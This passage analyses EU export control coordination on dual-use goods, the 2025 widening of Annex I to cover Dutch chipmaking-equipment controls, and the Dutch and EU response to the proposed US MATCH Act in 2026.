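In December 2024 member states agreed to discuss export control policy in the existing working party, at whatever level suited the subject, rather than create a separate forum. Several praised the precedent Belgium had set during its presidency earlier that year and suggested one high-level meeting per presidency. Some wanted the committee of member states' ambassadors to remain the coordinating body.

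Poland held a high-level meeting on 24 April 2025, ten days after the Council approved the annex. According to the Council of the EU's *Meeting of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2025), the agenda included the white paper and the evolution of export controls "in the current geopolitical environment". The Council's notice for November 2025 scheduled a second high-level meeting for 13 November, with an item on the future of export controls in the EU. The Austrian Parliament's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2025) records minutes for the April meetings, and a later entry by the Parliament records those for November.

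The Dutch therefore got most of what they had asked for, which was easy to grant because the presidency already chaired the working party. The Polish presidency planned its meeting for directors, a lower rank than the Dutch had suggested.

An American rule on AI chips had shown in January 2025 why such meetings might be useful. It exempted companies from ten member states from certain restrictions but required licences for those from the other seventeen. The Commission partly blamed the EU's fragmented export control system for this. Many governments were concerned, and there was broad agreement to raise the matter at a higher level, among either directors or ambassadors. Such a meeting can produce a common message to Washington but cannot stop a government from negotiating separately.

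### The case for leaving it voluntary

Voluntary coordination lets a government act on an urgent threat without waiting for the other 26 member states. It can first share sensitive information with a few partners, which matters if its case for a control relies on intelligence or on confidential talks in the multilateral regimes. The government responsible for national security also keeps the final decision.

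Governments were already sharing some of their plans before the recommendation. In December 2024, one member state told the working party about upcoming national controls based on proposals that had failed at Wassenaar. In January 2025, the group heard about developments in national controls on chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands was probably involved, since it extended its own list that April.

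It is unclear whether any state has used the recommendation to prepare a new list. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) names none, but this is weak evidence because the report mainly covers 2024, before the recommendation was in place. Governments may also have consulted each other confidentially, which is how the system is meant to work.

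The main objection is that a government under pressure can ignore the procedure. It can skip the questionnaire if Washington wants a control by a certain date. It can also read another state's draft and do nothing if Beijing threatens retaliation or a domestic company stands to lose sales. Valdis Dombrovskis preferred a single list for this kind of reason, calling it "much better" than a system in which goods can move freely to a member state with weaker controls (Export Compliance Daily, *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*, 2024).

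A duty to consult would not fully meet this objection either, because a government can consult all the others and still find that none of them adopts its controls. In January 2025 the Commission considered it a success that one member state had applied Article 10, far fewer than the white paper had suggested. More notice would not have given states without a chip equipment industry a reason to follow the Dutch list, as Schreinemacher had foreseen.

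## Uniform controls and a common EU voice

Calls for export controls "at EU level" can refer to uniform controls, which cover the same items in all 27 member states. They can also refer to a common position towards other powers, so that Washington or Beijing has to deal with the EU as a whole and not just with The Hague. Uniform controls would close the route through Portugal that worried the Commission, while a common position would help a government under foreign pressure. The EU could solve either problem without solving the other.

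### Two routes to a wider Annex I

The EU can add an item to Annex I by ordinary legislation. The Commission proposes an amendment to the Dual-Use Regulation, and the Parliament and the Council negotiate and adopt it. They can list anything they agree on, even if no multilateral regime has discussed it. But the procedure is slow, and once the regulation is open for amendment, either institution can try to change other parts of it. Governments that feared losing powers to the EU had good reason to avoid that, and the Council rejected this route in May 2024.

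Alternatively, the Commission can amend Annex I itself through a delegated act, which the Parliament and the Council can block but not rewrite. Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) quotes Article 17(1), which requires the amendment to be "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the regimes or by ratifying treaties. The amendment must also conform to any commitments the EU itself has made.

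This condition follows from the purpose of delegated acts. EU legislators may leave details to the Commission but must make the essential political choices themselves, including whether to restrict trade in a new technology. If governments have already promised their partners in an export control regime that they will control an item, the Commission is only putting that promise into EU law.

The commitments used to come from the regimes' decisions. After Russia began blocking those decisions, the Commission used promises that member states had made on the blocked items in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003, the September 2025 update of Annex I. It had proposed this approach in the white paper. According to Akin Gump, the update combined controls that the four regimes agreed in 2024 with commitments that member states had made, as Wassenaar members, on items that were still not on the Wassenaar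 list.

This reading of Article 17 is generous but defensible, because the quoted wording does not expressly require the regime itself to have adopted the control. An exporter could still argue that the legislators meant only formal regime decisions. The route removes Russia's veto but still depends on member states' consent, so it helps little with an item that many of them do not want to control.

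The Parliament and the Council normally have two months to object to a delegated act, which is why the 2025 update took effect only in mid-November. The Commission announced the next update on 14 September 2026. On the same timetable, it would have taken effect in the second half of November.

### Which Dutch items moved

Besides Dutch items, the 2025 update took in some that Spain had been controlling, including etching equipment and scanning electron microscopes. The main Dutch items compare with Annex I as follows:

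| Item | On a Dutch list from | In Annex I from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less | September 2023 | Yes |
| EUV pellicles | September 2023 | Yes |
| Deposition equipment | September 2023 | Some types, including atomic layer and epitaxial deposition |
| DUV immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres | September 2024 | No |
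| Quantum computers | December 2024 | Yes |
| Inspection and measuring equipment for chips | April 2025 | No, the Dutch control remains national |

Annex I therefore covers DUV immersion lithography machines, but only the newer ones. A German factory owner who wants to sell a used NXT:2000i to China now needs a German licence. Selling a used NXT:1980i there still does not require one, unless German officials learn of the sale and impose a licence requirement.

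When the Netherlands shortened its own list afterwards, the older immersion machines may have stayed on it because controlling them lacked the same support among Wassenaar members. The case for those controls had come largely from one ally, the United States.

### One list and 27 licensing authorities

A wider Annex I still leaves licensing decisions to national authorities. An authority must consult before it approves a sale that another member state has refused, but it can still approve the sale. This hardly matters for new ASML machines, because ASML applies for its licences in the Netherlands. It matters more for etching equipment or quantum computers, which companies in several member states may sell. A buyer whose Spanish supplier cannot get a licence may still find a supplier in another member state whose government is more willing to grant one.

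Changing this would require new legislation, and the evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation is the obvious place to argue for it. The public consultation opened on 23 July 2026, more than a year after the Commission had planned to begin the evaluation, and closed on 15 October. By then, the regulation's deadline for an evaluation was approaching.

The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* lists "a more unified approach across EU Member States" among the regulation's aims, alongside protecting human rights and reducing paperwork for companies. Respondents can therefore complain about differing lists and licensing decisions. But evaluating how well the regulation has unified controls is much less ambitious than proposing that the Commission issue licences, and the member states' reaction to the white paper suggests that such a proposal would fail.

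### The argument for a common voice

The Commission's case for joint action as a "counterweight" rests on how exposed a single member state is. A larger power can concentrate its pressure on one government. If that government gives in and imposes controls, it alone faces retaliation from the country they target, even though other governments may benefit from them. Joint action would spread this risk, and the larger power would gain less by pressuring any one government.

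The Dutch experience up to 2024 fits this account fairly well, since Washington negotiated with The Hague and Tokyo rather than Brussels. But ASML's monopoly on EUV machines gave the Netherlands bargaining power that most small states lack. A common EU position would also have given governments with no such industry, and perhaps quite different views on China, a say over ASML's exports. This may be another reason why the Dutch cabinet avoided presenting coordination as a form of protection when parliament asked about foreign pressure in 2024.

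By November 2026 the Dutch trade minister was seeking EU support because the US Congress was considering a bill that would override the Dutch licensing system.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in April, works in stages:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State departments list the chipmaking equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make well enough and in sufficient volume. "Sufficient" means enough to meet 75% of those countries' demand. The list must include all DUV immersion machines, whatever their overlay.
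2. US diplomats ask the allies that make such equipment to refuse licences for sending it anywhere in China. An exception covers existing factories that foreign companies own and operate there. The allies must also stop their companies from supplying or servicing Chinese plants that make advanced chips, as well as any facility of certain companies, including Huawei.
3. After 150 days, which the departments can extend once by up to 90, they certify whether each ally has done so.
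4. If an ally has not, and diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to that ally's exports.

The last step depends on a very broad claim of jurisdiction. The bill covers any foreign product that has any American content or contains chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology. Few modern machines would fall outside that scope. The Commerce Department could also act indirectly, by restricting what foreign companies do with American components.

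The bill defines servicing to include repairs, training, remote diagnosis and software updates. ASML would therefore have to stop supporting many of the machines it has already sold in China.

The House version is somewhat milder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension, and the law would expire after five years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

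The Netherlands already requires a licence for both the older and the newer immersion machines, so it could not comply with the Senate bill just by adding to its control list. The main disagreement is about how officials decide on applications. The Dutch government promised to judge each one separately and describes its controls as country-neutral, whereas the bill would require a policy of refusal aimed mainly at China. Annex I cannot resolve this disagreement either, because it does not govern the outcome of an application.

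### The bill's progress

Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put the MATCH Act and two other export control measures into the annual defence bill. Reiners (2026) judges in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that it still looked unlikely to pass until November. Then a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips reduced the influence of the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had argued for a softer line on China.

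On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three bills to the defence package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a good chance of becoming law. The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December, and Darroch expected a vote later that month (*Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026).

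### The American case

Supporters of the bill say the present system restricts American toolmakers more than their foreign competitors. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, calls this "the allied gap". If an American company cannot sell a tool to a Chinese chipmaker but a Dutch or Japanese company can sell an equivalent, China still gets the equipment and the American company loses the sale. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a Washington think tank's analysis, says the bill's stated goal is to close that gap.

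The complaint has substance. ASML sells a great deal in China with the Dutch government's permission. Nearly a third of its revenue came from there in 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Allied controls have also been slow. The Dutch lithography rule took effect almost eleven months after the American measures of October 2022, and the older immersion machines were added a year later. The bill's focus on servicing makes sense too, because a ban on new sales does not affect the machines already in Chinese factories.

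The bill would apply the same countrywide controls to equipment made in the United States, so the burden would not fall only on foreigners. The senators describe a diplomatic agreement, with "positive incentives" for allies, as the best path to alignment, but an ally facing a 150-day deadline may doubt this.

The case is weaker on what the bill would achieve. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the incentive he describes is real. The bill targets equipment that China cannot yet make in quantity. Banning such equipment hurts China most, but it also gives Chinese companies the most to gain from finding a replacement.

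Reiners adds that Beijing might retaliate against the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. When China restricted rare earths in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies suffered as well. Reiners also expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it applies the law. The Senate text leaves less discretion than Reiners expects, since it says the Commerce Department "shall" issue the regulations, but an administration could still enforce them loosely, in which case ASML's treatment would depend on who is president.

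### How the Netherlands and the EU responded

The Dutch government began by lobbying on its own. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in the spring that he had raised objections with Congress and the US government, particularly about the bill's reach beyond American borders, according to written answers quoted by the South China Morning Post. He went to Washington in June. That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains. The government hoped that joining would show Congress it was a reliable partner.

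That did not stop the bill, and on 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He said ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, which is only a slight exaggeration if the Senate's exception for foreign-owned factories survives. Quell reported that the cabinet was working closely with Brussels, because the bill would affect the whole EU, and preparing in case it passed. Two days later, Nieuws.nl's *Frankrijk deelt Nederlandse zorgen over de Match Act* (2026) reported that France shared the Dutch concerns.

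EU trade ministers met in Brussels on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relayed a Politico report. Several ministers raised the matter with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany had its own reasons to object, because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The Senate bill covers components as well as complete machines, so Germany might count as an ally that has to match the American controls.

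Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination with the United States "on an equal footing". According to the German news agency report *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), the EU also said it shared the American aim but objected to the coercion. Šefčovič did not threaten countermeasures in the remarks Xinhua carried.

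Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026) reported that he also defended the EU's export controls as effective and insisted that there was "no leakage". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own warnings about the patchwork of national controls. His claim was easier to defend in 2026 because Annex I by then covered the newer immersion machines, but control of the older ones still depended on the Dutch list. The claim also does not address the main American complaint, which is about sales that the Dutch government knowingly permits.

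### What the common voice could achieve

The meeting gave the Netherlands public support from the Commission and the EU's two largest economies, which it had lacked in 2023. It did not visibly slow the bill, since Scott endorsed the chip measures three days later. Part of the difficulty was that the ministers were speaking to Greer, a member of the administration, while the decision was up to Congress. The Dutch lower house therefore wrote to Congress directly, an unusual step for a parliament, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced on 4 December that the cabinet would send its own letter. Sjoerdsma then cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington.

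The Netherlands did not have to give up any powers to get the EU's support. Sjoerdsma still insisted that "the Netherlands decides its own export control policy" (quoted by Darroch), and the other governments were in effect defending the Dutch right to decide. In 2024 the Dutch had feared that more European influence might give the Commission more power, but that did not happen here.

But the same division of powers limits what the EU can offer in return. The Senate bill calls for a promise to refuse licences, which Šefčovič cannot make because the Commission does not issue them. The Dutch government would still have to decide on any deal over ASML's sales. The other governments have also given up little so far by offering their support. They would face a harder choice if the Dutch asked them to share the losses from US penalties on ASML, or from Chinese retaliation against the Netherlands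 for complying.
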